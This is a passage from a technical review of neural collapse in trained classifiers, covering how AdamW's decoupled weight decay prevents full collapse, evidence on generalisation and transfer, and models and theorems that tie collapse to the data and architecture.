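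Coupled and decoupled weight decay differ for Adam, which divides the averaged gradient of each parameter by a running estimate of its typical size, so that parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Coupled decay includes the penalty's gradient in this division, while decoupled decay, used in AdamW, applies the penalty separately. The objective of the unconstrained feature model contains the penalty, so the theorems about its minima describe coupled decay. AdamW does not minimise that objective, and the landscape theorem does not determine where it ends up.

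### The sum of the weight vectors

To study this difference, Zhao and colleagues introduced a metric, NC0, which measures the length of the sum of the weight vectors, s = w_1 + … + w_K. The centred class means add up to zero by construction. Under NC3, each weight vector is its centred class mean times a shared constant, so the weight vectors must also add up to zero. Strictly, NC3 requires only that s become negligible relative to ‖W‖, because it compares matrices scaled to norm 1. If ‖W‖ stays bounded, s must tend to zero.

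For SGD with cross-entropy, we can calculate how s changes in any network with a linear last layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is ΓHᵀ, where Γ again contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Each column of Γ adds up to zero, as in the proof for d = K, so the sum of the gradient's rows is also zero. Therefore only weight decay changes s, and with decoupled decay each step multiplies s by 1 − ηλ.

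This formula closely matches one real training run. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on Fashion-MNIST for 200 epochs, with 469 steps per epoch, following the recipe of Papyan and colleagues. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that starts at 0.0679 and falls tenfold after each third of training, the formula predicts that s shrinks by 69%. The measured decrease was 68.9%.

Momentum makes each step a running sum of past gradients, which amplifies coupled decay. With a momentum of 0.9, every contribution to the gradient, including the penalty, eventually counts ten times. Momentum does not amplify decoupled decay in this way. In the same experiment with coupled decay, s fell by more than 99.5%. Under SGD, then, decoupling mainly makes weight decay weaker relative to the loss, and a larger λ can make up for it.

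### Six optimisers compared

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-9 and VGG-9 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SGD, Adam and Signum, which keeps only the sign of each averaged gradient, and a version of each with decoupled weight decay. For every combination of network, dataset and optimizer, they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay strengths, for a total of 3,888 runs. About 2,500 of them reached at least 99% training accuracy.

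The table shows the final metrics for a ResNet-9 on Fashion-MNIST. The first four rows use the recipe of Papyan and colleagues. Each of the other rows shows one optimiser's run with the lowest NC3 among its runs with more than 99% training accuracy. SGDW is SGD with decoupled weight decay.

| Optimiser | Run | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | NC0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Standard recipe | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
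| SGDW | Standard recipe | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Adam | Standard recipe | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| AdamW | Standard recipe | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 5.33 |
| SGD | Lowest NC3 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.00002 |
| SGDW | Lowest NC3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Adam | Lowest NC3 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| AdamW | Lowest NC3 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 8.09 |

NC3 starts near 1.41, the distance between two perpendicular matrices of norm 1. The best runs with SGD, Adam and SGDW bring it below 0.2, but AdamW only reaches 0.49, even with a weight decay of 5, and its NC0 rises during training instead of falling. Signum with decoupled decay has an NC3 of 1.40 under the standard recipe, so its weight vectors hardly align with the class means.

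In its best run, however, AdamW has the lowest NC2 and ties for the lowest NC1. Its features collapse and their means come close to a simplex ETF, but the weight vectors do not match those means. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse, and they reject an earlier report of collapse under AdamW by Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, whose NC3 values were also around 0.5. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because there is no accepted threshold for calling a network collapsed.

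In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the total weight decay of a ResNet-9 on MNIST at 0.0005 and shifted it in stages from the decoupled to the coupled form. As they did so, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy stayed about the same. This isolates the effect of coupling better than comparing separately tuned optimisers. The result also agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues, since they used Adam rather than AdamW.

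### Where the extra sum comes from

The cause is easiest to see in sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and so changes every parameter by the same amount. It is Adam with all averaging turned off. Zhao and colleagues analysed it in the one-layer model with one example per class, fixing the features at a simplex ETF and training only W.

With ten classes and a W that treats them all alike, the gradient in each column of W is proportional to −9 for one class and 1 for each of the other nine, so the entries add up to zero. Taking signs changes the entries to one −1 and nine 1s, which add up to 8. The optimiser therefore pushes the weight vectors in a common direction at every step.

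With decoupled decay this push never stops. The weights converge to

W = (2I − J)/λ,

where J is the K by K matrix of ones. Each column adds up to −(K−2)/λ, so the sum of the weight vectors does not vanish unless K = 2. With coupled decay, the penalty enters before the sign is taken and can reverse it. If the diagonal entries are a and the others −b, the penalty balances the loss when a = (K−1)b, and the columns then add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum tends to zero in this case for a suitable learning rate that decreases to zero. (The overview table in their paper lists these two results the wrong way round.)

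The extra sum has no effect on the classifier's decisions or the cross-entropy, because it only adds the same number to all K scores of an example. If we subtract the column averages from the limit above, we get

(2/λ)(I − J/K),

which is exactly a simplex ETF. For ten classes, the NC3 metric of the uncentred weights is nevertheless 0.89, so NC3 can be far from zero when the only defect is a shared vector that cancels out of every prediction.

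Part of AdamW's high NC3 in real networks may have the same cause. In the ResNet-9 under the standard recipe, the smallest singular value of W grew during AdamW training. This value is zero for a simplex ETF and would grow if the weight vectors acquired a common part. Centring the weight vectors before computing NC3 would show how much a common part contributes to the scores.

The theorem also assumes that the features lie along particular coordinate axes. Sign-based methods, unlike gradient descent, behave differently when the features are rotated, so the exact limit does not carry over to every orientation, let alone to a network whose features change during training.

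### The one-layer model shows the same difference

Zhao and colleagues also ran the optimisers on the one-layer model, with ten classes, 10,000 examples, 512 dimensions, and both W and H trainable. Among runs with perfect training accuracy, AdamW's final NC0 and NC3 were at least ten times those of Adam or SGD with decoupled decay.

AdamW fails in the same way when features are free variables, so its failure in real networks is not, by itself, evidence against treating them as free. The mistake is assuming that every optimiser minimises the penalised objective. A theory of AdamW could replace that assumption and keep the model.

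Newer optimisers remain largely untested. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares Adam and gradient descent with Muon, which makes the singular values of each weight update roughly equal. In a simplified analytical model, Muon has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than the other two when each first reaches a given loss. This is another case in which feature geometries differ at equal loss, but it does not establish whether Muon leads to collapse.

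### Is weight decay necessary?

Zhao and colleagues describe weight decay as essential for collapse in practice, while Ji and colleagues attribute collapse to gradient descent and cross-entropy alone. The two claims are about different lengths of training.

Without weight decay, each SGD step multiplies s by 1, so the sum of the weight vectors keeps its random initial value. Collapse is still possible in the limit, because ‖W‖ grows without bound and s becomes negligible beside it. But this growth is very slow. In the one-layer model, the gap between the correct and wrong scores grows roughly like log t, and ‖W‖ grows roughly like √(log t). Halving the size of s relative to ‖W‖ requires ‖W‖ to double and the gap to quadruple, which raises t to its fourth power. If s reaches a certain share of ‖W‖ at time 10⁴, it reaches half that share at about 10¹⁶.

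Networks trained without a penalty approached collapse slowly, as the model predicts. Ji and colleagues plotted the steady progress of their unpenalised ResNets against log(log t), a scale on which even a very slow decline is visible. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 without weight decay for 2,000 epochs, although it classified every training image correctly after 40 epochs. It ended with an NC1 of about 0.2, an NC2 of 0.55 and an NC3 of 0.7. The best SGD run with weight decay reached 0.02, 0.19 and 0.13 in 200 epochs. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, these measurements cannot rule out eventual collapse, but they show that the unpenalised limit is a poor guide to networks trained for any realistic time.

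Training with AdamW for 2,000 epochs did not produce full neural collapse either. NC1 and NC2 improved for some strengths of weight decay, but NC0 and NC3 barely changed. AdamW converges to a different solution, whereas SGD without weight decay may only be slow to reach collapse.

### Speed, activation and feature length

The model also predicts a particular feature length for given penalties. Rupa measured the average feature length at collapse in fully connected networks with five hidden layers and in ResNet-20s. Rupa usually counted a network as collapsed when its NC1 metric first fell below 0.01. Most settings had three runs, and all runs switched to squared error after 200 epochs.

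To test whether the starting scale matters, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3, 1 or 3 after the first 200 epochs, which gave average feature lengths of 4.9, 16 and 49. All nine networks collapsed, and their features then had an average length between 1.05 and 1.10. This agrees with the model, in which the length at the optimum depends on the loss and the penalties but not on the starting values. Raising the weight decay from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ also left the length close to 1.

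The architecture and the dataset had much larger effects, as the table of average feature lengths at collapse shows.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-20 | 5.87 | 1.68 | 1.52 |

The fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 met only a looser criterion, an NC1 below 0.05. The two kinds of network used different optimisers, but this does not explain the gap on MNIST, because the lengths were 1.10 and 7.47 when both used Adam.

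Rupa derives a length of about 0.95 from a simplified version of the model, close to the 1.05 of the fully connected network on MNIST. The agreement depends on penalising only one feature per class. If we penalise all 6,000 features of each class separately, with the same strength as the weights, the formulas for the optimal solution give a length of about 0.10. The result depends on how we translate ordinary weight decay into a penalty on H, and no version of the calculation takes account of the architecture or the images. The model explains why a preferred length exists but does not predict its value in a given network.

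The model's theorems describe optimal solutions and don't cover the speed of collapse, which varied with the network. Widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units reduced the average time to collapse from 383 epochs to 257. Rupa also reports that networks with three hidden layers collapse faster than those with two, five or seven. The evidence for this is weak, because the networks with two and three layers had to meet only the looser criterion and their results varied widely between runs. Under the strict criterion, networks with five layers took 297 epochs and those with seven took 340.

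The activation function affected how far collapse went. Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU got below 0.01. Among the smooth functions, networks with tanh or GELU reached 0.05 but not 0.01, and those with SiLU levelled off near 0.05. The model cannot account for these differences, because at its optimum the features of a class coincide exactly, whatever function produced them.

### Larger networks and transformers

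Most of these tests used small networks and ten classes. Rupa could not obtain collapse on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-20 under any of three optimiser settings, because switching to squared error destabilised the learned features. This was a failure of the training procedure, so it is weak evidence about whether collapse occurs with a hundred classes under other procedures.

On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 90 epochs and again found that AdamW did not produce full collapse. The effect of coupling therefore extends to larger images and more classes, although they tested only Adam and AdamW because of limited computing resources.

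The evidence from transformers is mixed. Rupa trained a small vision transformer on MNIST with AdamW and obtained an NC1 between 0.015 and 0.021 and an NC2 of about 0.05, which fits the pattern of collapsed features under AdamW. The average feature length was nearly the same in every run, but a normalisation step just before the last layer largely determines this length. Before that step, the lengths varied by about 15% between runs.

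Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10, where the contrast between Adam and AdamW was less clear. As they increased weight decay, NC0 rose and then fell for both optimisers, and NC3 fell and then rose. They kept every run with at least 50% training accuracy, so some networks may have been far from the terminal phase. A decisive test would need transformers that fit their training data completely under both kinds of weight decay.

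## What does the model leave out?

The one-layer model describes only training examples, so the experiments that test it measure collapse on the training set. This collapse determines little about how well a network classifies new images. When Zhu and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the networks still collapsed on the training set, but they could do no better than chance on the test set because the labels had nothing to do with the pictures.

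### Collapse on new inputs

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran distinguish train collapse from test collapse. A training procedure shows train collapse if the features of all training examples of a class converge to one point as training continues forever. It shows test collapse if, for training sets of every size, the features of each new input also converge to one of K points, where K is the number of classes. The weak form of test collapse allows a new input's features to converge to the wrong class's point, while the strong form requires them to converge to the point of the input's most probable class.

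Strong test collapse is unrealistic, because it would mean that a network trained on ten examples classifies new inputs as well as any classifier can. Weak test collapse is possible but does not guarantee accuracy. For example, we could add layers that turn the network's decision into a one-hot vector and treat this vector as the feature. Every new input would then be mapped to one of K points, even if the network's decisions were often wrong.

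Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each and measured the ratio of feature variance within classes to variance between class means. This ratio usually became very small on the training images but stayed well above zero on the test images in every setting. When they increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the ratio fell on the test images and rose on the training images. The runs ended at a training loss of 10⁻⁶, and with unlimited training the ratio on the training images should go to zero for every training set size. At any realistic stopping point, though, the network with the lower ratio on the training images can be the worse classifier.

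Good test performance does not require collapse either. Large language models are often trained on each piece of text at most once, so they never enter the phase in which collapse develops. Hui and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained this way performed as well as networks that fitted their training sets completely.

### Does collapse help with new classes?

Many applications reuse the features of a trained network for a different task. Suppose a network learns to separate CIFAR-10 images into two superclasses, each containing five of the original classes. If the features of new images collapse to two points, one for each superclass, no classifier that uses only these features can exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because it has to give the same answer for all five classes at a point.

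Hui and colleagues tested a similar case by training a ResNet-18 on two superclasses of four classes each. They saved the network at several stages and retrained each saved copy to recognise all eight classes. Copies saved at stages with stronger train collapse were less accurate on the eight classes. A small fully connected network, first trained to separate odd from even digits, gave the same result. The copies saved later had also trained for longer on the coarse labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of collapse.

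The opposing case comes from Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. For two classes with mean features μ_1 and μ_2 and feature variances v_1 and v_2, they define

V = (v_1 + v_2) / (2‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²).

They prove that if V is small on the training examples of two classes, it is also small on new examples, up to terms that shrink as the number of examples grows. They then treat the classes as random draws from a larger collection. If the network was trained on many such classes and keeps the class means apart, V should also be small for classes it has never seen.

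A small V makes learning from a few examples easy. If every pair among k new classes has the value V, a classifier that picks the nearest of the class means, each estimated from m examples, has an expected error of at most

16(k − 1)(1 + 1/m)V.

The bound is loose. With five classes and five examples of each, it guarantees an error below 10% only when V is below about 0.0013. For Gaussian features, the bounds are much tighter.

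When Galanti and colleagues increased the number of training classes from 5 to 60, V on new classes fell and accuracy from few examples rose. On Mini-ImageNet, a simple linear classifier using a wide ResNet's features reached 58% accuracy on five new classes from one example of each, and 72% from five examples of each, where guessing gives 20%. In most datasets, V was still much larger on the new classes than on the training classes.

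Hui and colleagues studied the effect of increasing collapse on the training set with a fixed number of examples, whereas the guarantee of Galanti and colleagues requires many examples and many classes. A small V on the new classes is useful almost by definition, because their features are then already well separated, but a small V on the training classes can come from discarding distinctions that a new task needs, as with the two superclasses. The unconstrained feature model predicts V only on the training set, where it is zero at the optimum. Everything else in the bound depends on the feature map, which the model omits.

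Training on many classes does not always prevent the loss. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained networks on a hundred ImageNet classes. They discouraged collapse in the encoder, the main part of the network, by adding a term to the training objective that pushes neighbouring features apart. They placed a projector after the encoder, with two layers whose weights they fixed as simplex matrices to encourage collapse. The table compares features from the encoder and the projector. Transfer error is the error on the classes of eight other datasets, and detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

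| Network | Features | NC1 | Error on original classes | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG-17 | Projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 20.1% | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 16.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | Encoder | 5.77 | 33.9% | 52.6% | 90.9% |
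| Small vision transformer | Projector | 2.75 | 32.0% | 63.5% | 83.2% |

The more collapsed features were better for the original classes and for detecting unfamiliar images, but worse for learning new classes. Depth is a possible confounder, because the projector comes after the encoder and later layers are usually more specialised. Harun and colleagues also compared two ways of normalising the encoder's features in a VGG-17. The one with weaker collapse had a transfer error of 41.9%, compared with 52.0% for the other. Depth was the same in both, but the normalisation could have helped transfer for other reasons.

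Other recent work separates collapse from generalisation. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) studies networks whose test accuracy improves long after they have fitted the training set. Its bound on the test error uses the within-class variance over all possible inputs, not over the training examples. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares a standard ResNet-18 with one trained to avoid collapse, and finds that a measure computed from the scores tracks generalisation in both. *CÆNL* (2026) cites Hong and Ling's finding that shallow ReLU networks can collapse and still generalise poorly when the input signal is weak.

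Mixon and colleagues acknowledged at the start that the model was not a theory of test accuracy, and this is its best defence. The criticism therefore applies to using the model's theorems to explain why networks perform well on new data, not to the theorems themselves.

### Differences that survive inside a class

Photographs within a class can also differ in ways that the labels do not record. At the model's optimum, these differences disappear completely from the features. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether this happens in a real network by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and training on the five coarse labels until the network converged. The features appeared to have collapsed, but an unsupervised clustering method could recover the original ten classes from the small variation that remained.

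This result also limits the superclass argument. The 20% ceiling holds only if the features of new images are identical. Features that are close but not identical can still keep the original classes distinguishable, and a later classifier can use the remaining differences if they are large enough relative to the noise.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) looks for a different kind of structure using the functional connectome, a brain-imaging concept that describes which regions are active together. Late in training, the connectomes within each class became more variable even as the features showed NC1 and NC2. The average connectomes of different classes moved apart, but not to equal distances. Standard collapse metrics do not measure these patterns, so a network can approximately meet the collapse criteria and still represent examples within a class differently and separate some pairs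 of classes more than others.

For the angles between class means, it is often reasonable to treat the effects the model leaves out as small corrections to the feature geometry it describes. But the model can't predict these corrections, because they are zero at its optimum for every dataset.

### Tying the features to a starting point

Tirer and colleagues changed the model to allow incomplete collapse. They assume that an earlier layer has already produced a feature matrix H_0, and they penalise the distance between H_0 and the final features H. With squared error and no bias, their objective is

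(1/(2N))‖WH − Y‖² + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (β/(2N))‖H − H_0‖².

If β is zero, this is the original model. A large β keeps H close to H_0, as when a single layer separates them. This assumption suits residual networks best, since each of their blocks adds a correction to its input. The model can also represent some pairs of classes as more similar than others. If cats and dogs start close together in H_0, they remain closer to each other than to trucks when β is large.

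To see why collapse is now incomplete, take two examples of the same class. Let δ_0 be the difference between their starting features and δ the difference between their final ones. Setting the derivative with respect to each feature to zero and subtracting the two equations gives

(WᵀW + (Nλ_H + β)I) δ = β δ_0.

The labels cancel because they are the same for both examples. The matrix on the left has only positive eigenvalues, so δ is zero only if δ_0 is zero. With λ_H > 0, every difference shrinks, but by a finite factor.

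In the earlier example with ten classes, a hundred examples each and penalties of 0.0005, Nλ_H is 0.5. At the collapsed solution, WᵀW has the eigenvalue 9.5 in the ten directions that the classifier uses. With β = 100, differences in those directions shrink to 100/110, or 91% of their original size, while differences in all other directions shrink only to 99.5%. Ten successive layers with this effect would reduce the differences to 39% and 95%, respectively. Features can therefore collapse gradually with depth, while most of the scatter that the classifier ignores can survive.

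Tirer and colleagues proved that for any H_0 with within-class scatter, the ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) is smaller for H than for H_0 when β is large enough. A large β makes the step from H_0 to H resemble a short piece of the central-path flow, along which this ratio always falls. They describe the result as the first proof that an NC1 metric decreases with depth. They also trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 one hidden layer at a time, keeping the earlier layers fixed, and the NC1 metrics fell as they added layers.

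They also calculated how a deviation in H_0 affects H when the features are already close to collapse. In the numerical example, a deviation in one class changes the features of another class by at most about 1% of the deviation's size. The scatter that remains within a class therefore comes mainly from that class's own starting features. Some deviations do not shrink at all, but these do not affect within-class scatter, which may explain why NC1 usually reaches lower values than NC2 in practice.

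In the model, doubling the feature penalty λ_H reduces the scatter further, whereas doubling the weight penalty λ_W shrinks the last layer and weakens the reduction. Tirer and colleagues compared this prediction with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by doubling or removing weight decay, either in the last layer or in all the layers before it. Changing weight decay in the earlier layers had the larger effect on NC1 and NC2 under both losses. But those layers contain nearly all of the network's weights, and many other theories would therefore predict the same result.

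The perturbation model accounts for partial collapse but does not explain where the matrix H_0 comes from. The inputs enter the model only through H_0, which the researcher has to supply.

### Calculating collapse from the inputs

Kernel methods allow a direct calculation. A kernel is a function Q(x, x′) that gives the inner product of the features of two inputs. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, showed that the NC1 metric depends on the features only through these inner products. For equal classes,

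- tr(Σ_W) is the average of Q(x, x) over all examples minus the average of Q over all pairs within a class, and
- tr(Σ_B) is the average of Q over all pairs within a class minus the average over all pairs in the training set,

where the pairs include each example with itself. For some very wide networks, the kernel has an explicit formula, so the metric follows from the data.

They compared two such kernels for networks with one hidden layer. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel describes an infinitely wide network before training, when its weights are random. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes training in the "lazy" regime, in which an infinitely wide network fits the labels while its internal representation hardly changes. Because the NTK takes training into account, one might expect it to represent more collapsed features.

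Kothapalli and Tirer found that, for two well-separated one-dimensional Gaussian classes on opposite sides of zero, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) shows no more collapse than the kernel of the untrained network. With ReLU and large classes, the expected NC1 metric is the same for both kernels. If the class means are −μ and μ and both variances are σ², the metric is proportional to σ²/μ². More tightly clustered inputs therefore give more tightly clustered features, an effect that the unconstrained feature model cannot represent. In simulations with more input dimensions, the NTK again showed no more collapse than the untrained network, and with ReLU it showed less.

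The activation function also matters. For means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 0.25, the metric was about 0.11 with ReLU and about 0.008 with the error function, an S-shaped curve that flattens for large inputs. Trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units also collapsed further with the error function than with ReLU. This result does not hold for every architecture, since Rupa found that deeper networks collapsed further with ReLU than with tanh, another S-shaped function.

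These results suggest that collapse requires the features to change substantially during training. Kothapalli and Tirer therefore tried a third kernel, developed by Seroussi and colleagues, that adapts to the training data and to the network's finite width. For separable classes and 500 hidden units, it gave more collapse than the fixed kernels when there were at least eight input dimensions and 512 examples, as trained networks did. For overlapping classes, it was reasonably accurate up to 32 dimensions, but at 64 and 128 dimensions the trained networks' NC1 was almost twice what the kernel predicted.

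The adaptive kernel has no simple solution, and nobody has proved that the solution to its equations is unique. The study also used mostly artificial Gaussian data and shallow networks. It shows that the data can determine the amount of collapse but does not yet provide a formula for a ResNet trained on photographs. In high dimensions, the raw inputs were sometimes more collapsed than the features, so a low NC1 can reflect easy data instead of successful learning.

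### Collapse through feature learning

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, propose a mechanism in which the data have a central role. For a trained predictor f, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its input, with one column per class. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

M = (1/N) Σ J(x)J(x)ᵀ,

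summed over the training examples. This matrix is large in input directions that change the prediction and zero in directions that never affect it. Multiplying the data by M^(1/2) therefore strengthens the useful directions and removes the irrelevant ones.

A linear predictor shows how this produces collapse. Suppose f(x) = Bᵀx fits the one-hot labels exactly. Its derivatives are the same everywhere, so M = BBᵀ. After multiplication by M^(1/2), the inner product of two examples x and x′ is

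xᵀMx′ = (Bᵀx) · (Bᵀx′) = y · y′,

where y and y′ are their labels. This equals 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 otherwise. The features of each class now coincide, and different classes are at right angles. One multiplication has produced an orthogonal frame.

An exact linear fit requires inputs with enough independent dimensions. To handle more general data, Beaglehole and colleagues use the Deep Recursive Feature Machine (Deep RFM), which builds a deep network without training all its layers together. At each layer, it fits a kernel predictor to the labels, computes M, multiplies the data by M^(1/2), and applies a random nonlinear map. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the features were close to a simplex ETF after 18 layers. Multiplying by M^(1/2) caused all the improvement in NC1, while the random maps made NC1 worse.

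The distance from exact collapse provably shrinks by a constant factor per layer, until only a small error remains, if the kernels are nearly linear on high-dimensional data and the random maps are nonlinear enough to keep the examples linearly independent. The inputs matter here because they determine the predictor and its derivatives at every layer.

The connection to ordinary networks is less direct. Earlier work found that, for a layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW often resembles the AGOP for the layer's inputs. Beaglehole and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to write each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ, and measured NC1 before and after multiplying by SVᵀ. Across fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets, most of the reduction in scatter occurred at this step. Multiplying by U does not change inner products, so the result means that the weights account for more of the reduction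 than the ReLU does.

The evidence fits the mechanism proposed by Beaglehole and colleagues but does not prove it. The average correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was about 0.74 in a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, far above chance but well below 1. The networks also started from small weights, where the correlation is most reliable. The class means came close to the predicted symmetric arrangement only in the last layer, and they attribute this to the low-rank bias of such networks.

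The two explanations also have something in common. Beaglehole and colleagues proved that if kernel regression is optimized over the kernel matrix as well as the coefficients, the best kernel matrix is YᵀY, the collapsed one. The matrix can be any positive semi-definite matrix with non-negative entries and ones on the diagonal, so the problem no longer depends on the inputs, much as when the features become free variables. The AGOP adds a concrete account of how a layer could use the data to approach that solution.

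### What does a set of features cost?

The model accounts for the training data and earlier layers only through a simple penalty or constraint on the features. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) object to this most directly in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, calling it "far from being equivalent to end-to-end training".

The size of the difference is easy to calculate if a single linear layer produces the features, so that h = Ax. Let X be the matrix of inputs and suppose its columns are linearly independent. The smallest value of ‖A‖² that produces a given H is

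tr(H (XᵀX)⁻¹ Hᵀ),

which equals ‖H‖² for every H only if the inputs are at right angles and have length 1. Take two inputs of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. Giving them the same feature of length 1 costs 1.05, but giving them opposite features of length 1 costs 20. The unconstrained feature model assigns both choices a cost of 2.

The simple proof of NC1 works because, in the model, every feature of a class minimises the same function, so all of them are equal. The proof no longer works with the true penalty, which for each feature depends on the other features and on the inputs, so two examples of a class may have different best features. The penalty for deep ReLU networks has no such simple formula, but it also depends on the data.

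Zhu and colleagues found similar collapse metrics in networks trained with either kind of penalty, which is the best empirical evidence that the choice matters little. But those metrics don't measure feature length, which varied with the architecture in Rupa's experiments. The choice of penalty therefore seems to matter least for the angles between classes of equal size and most for results that depend on the penalty's strength, such as the ratio at which rare classes merge.

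### Features that cannot move independently

In a real network, all the training examples share the same weights, so changing one feature also changes others. Tirer and colleagues give this as a reason why the deepest features do not reach exact collapse. Let g_j be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature of example j. Under gradient flow without penalties, a free feature follows h_i′ = −g_i. With h = Ax, it follows

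h_i′ = −Σ_j (x_i · x_j) g_j.

If two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 belong to different classes and have opposite gradients, their features separate at only a tenth of the speed of free features. If their gradients are equal, their features move in the same direction at 1.9 times the speed of free features. Shared weights therefore make the features of similar inputs easier to move in the same direction but harder to separate.

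When the features are a linear function Ax of the input, sharing A across inputs can also stop training. If the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the loss has the same gradient with respect to the features of −1 and 1, their effects on A cancel. The input 0 has no effect on A, so no feature moves, although moving all three could reduce the loss if they were free. Deeper networks replace the inner products x_i · x_j, which couple the features, with products of derivatives that change during training. The lazy regime is the special case in which these products stay fixed.

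Every critical point of the one-layer model is either optimal or a strict saddle, but this theorem does not rule out such failures because it describes the loss as a function of W and H, not of a network's weights. A large network may have enough freedom to avoid them, but practical networks do not always do so. For example, the VGG-13 that Markou and colleagues trained with a fixed simplex often failed to fit its training data.

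If every path of training leads to the same solution, the model's errors about the path mainly affect its predictions of training speed. This is the best reply to the objection, and it is strongest for the penalised one-layer model. It is much weaker for deep models and unpenalised training, where gradient descent can converge to different arrangements depending on the path it takes. The optimiser matters too, as Zhao and colleagues found with AdamW. The model's most secure predictions about a trained network's features are therefore those that depend only on the minimum, and even these require a proof that the network can reach that minimum with ordinary weight decay.

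## When can the model be proved to describe a full network?

Several groups have proved collapse, or part of it, for networks that compute their features from actual inputs. Three of these groups study networks with two or three layers: Hong and Ling; Wu and Mondelli; and Min, Zhu and Vidal, in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025). Jacot and colleagues study deep networks that end in linear layers. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) studies very deep residual networks. Some of these theorems describe the parameters with the lowest loss, and others describe the parameters that training reaches.

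| Theorem | Network | Condition on the data | Conclusion | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Ling | Two or three layers with ReLU | Two layers: many input dimensions or little noise. Three layers: no two inputs parallel | Full collapse | Best solutions |
| Min and colleagues | Two layers with ReLU | Inputs of different classes more than 90 degrees apart | Collapse in direction, not length | Trained solutions |
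| Wu and Mondelli | One very wide nonlinear layer, then two linear ones | Distinct, bounded inputs | NC1 | Trained solutions |
| Jacot and colleagues | Deep, ending in linear layers | Linearly independent outputs of the first layer | NC1, and under further conditions NC2 and NC3 | NC1: trained solutions. NC2 and NC3: mainly best solutions |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Very deep ResNets and transformers | No identical inputs with different labels | Approximate full collapse | Best solutions |

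### What one hidden layer can collapse

Hong and Ling consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. Its features are h = ReLU(Ax), where each input x has p entries. They penalise the feature matrix H directly, through ‖H‖², as the unconstrained feature model does, instead of penalising A. This simplifies the problem to finding when the network can produce a collapsed optimum of the model. The network can produce only some of the feature matrices that the model allows, so any optimum of the model that it can produce is also optimal for the network.

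With non-negative features, the best class means are at right angles, so no hidden unit can be positive for two classes. Up to scale, a unit with weight vector β that represents class k must satisfy

β · x = 1 for every x in class k, and β · x ≤ 0 for every x in another class.

Each class needs at least one such unit. Widening the layer does not help, because every additional unit has to meet the same conditions.

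No β meets these conditions if a hyperplane cannot separate class k from the rest. They also usually fail if n is larger than p, because β has only p entries to satisfy n equations. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and each class has 5,000 training images, so a network of this kind cannot collapse the full dataset except by coincidence. A suitable β always exists if all N inputs are linearly independent, which requires p to be at least N.

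Between these extremes, the noise in the data matters. Hong and Ling model each class as a Gaussian cluster and show that slightly more than (K+1)n/2 input dimensions are enough at any noise level. For ten classes this is about 5.5n instead of 10n. With fewer dimensions, but still more than n, the clusters have to be tight. For two classes with means μ and −μ and noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, collapse is possible with high probability if σ/‖μ‖ is below a constant times

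√((p − n)/(p log n)).

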